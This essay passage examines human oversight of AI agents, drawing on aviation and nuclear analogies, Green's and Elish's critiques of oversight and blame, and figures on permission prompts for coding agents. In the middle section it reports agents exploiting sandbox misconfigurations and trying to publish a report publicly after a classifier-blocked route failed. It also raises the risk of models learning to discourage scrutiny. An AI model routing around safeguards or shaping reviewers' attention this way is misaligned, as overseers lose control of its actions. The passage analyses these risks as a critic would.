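Users have no simulator sessions or annual examinations. Employers could provide some of this training. The National Academies report cites studies in which people who regularly did part of the work by hand kept their skills and stayed more engaged. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving a break or more training to reviewers who miss them, though they admit that this is also a form of workplace surveillance. A student using an assistant at home will get none of this, which is a reason to rely less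 on the student's vigilance and more on limits built into the product.

Models also change far more often than aircraft. Pilots train on one type and expect it to behave the same way next year, whereas an assistant's user may get a new model overnight. This also affects the evidence, because the trial design that Wang and Baiocchi propose for long-term effects assumes that the algorithm stays fixed. Companies could at least repeat the planted-command test after each major update. Mitchell and colleagues describe another possible danger, which they have not measured. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the next model may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

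The last and most serious difference is that agents look for another way when something blocks them, which TCAS and MCAS did not do. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent tests of unreleased models and found that models had used configuration mistakes in their sandboxes, though none of this compromised outside systems. In another case, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it.

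People want agents to be persistent. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. If it makes no progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. By then the user may be deep in a long session, and at that stage the testers caught about one dangerous command in 20. It would be safer to end the task or bring in someone who has not been approving requests for hours.

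This strengthens the argument for controls that work without an agent's cooperation. The nuclear industry adopted such controls even for machines that could not scheme. It still gives no reason to assume that an agent will stop because someone told it to.

### Oversight as an excuse

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government, and argues that such oversight can make matters worse. He argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise faulty systems because an agency can point to the official who makes the final decision. In his view, this lets both the vendor and the agency escape responsibility for the harm.

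In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when something goes wrong in an automated system, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where news coverage concentrated on operators' errors and reported the design faults further down. She also points to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

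After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within days that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking whenever the system was driving.

Elish overstates the helplessness of the Three Mile Island crew when she says they lacked the information or authority to correct the problem. They had the authority to stop the injection pumps and used it, but they lacked the training to recognize the signs of a leak. Her argument still holds because it is about how people divide blame, but it has exceptions. After the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. By the time they reported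 the accidents, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Defenders of oversight accept much of this. Mitchell and colleagues agree that present arrangements wear down overseers, but they think agents are too unpredictable to run without oversight. They would separate the person who approves an agent's work from the person who benefits from it, and rely on audits and rotation, which still help when a reviewer is tired. An individual developer using a coding agent does not meet the first condition, because the same person approves the work and benefits from it. Tsamados et al. (2024) would treat control as something that people and systems produce together, rather than as one person's supervision of a machine. That describes a reactor crew well, but sharing control also makes it easier for each party to say that another one had it.

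Green's own remedy is more practical. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. This process is compatible with better-designed oversight, since a well-designed scheme should be able to pass. EASA similarly suggests that applicants show whether the expected human role is realistic.

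According to Anthropic's own figures, permission requests would fail such a test as the main safeguard for coding agents. The figures also weaken any company's claim that a user accepted the risk by clicking "approve". A maker that knows from an experiment that its users will miss most dangerous commands is in much the same position as Boeing was with MCAS, although Boeing had not run a comparable experiment.
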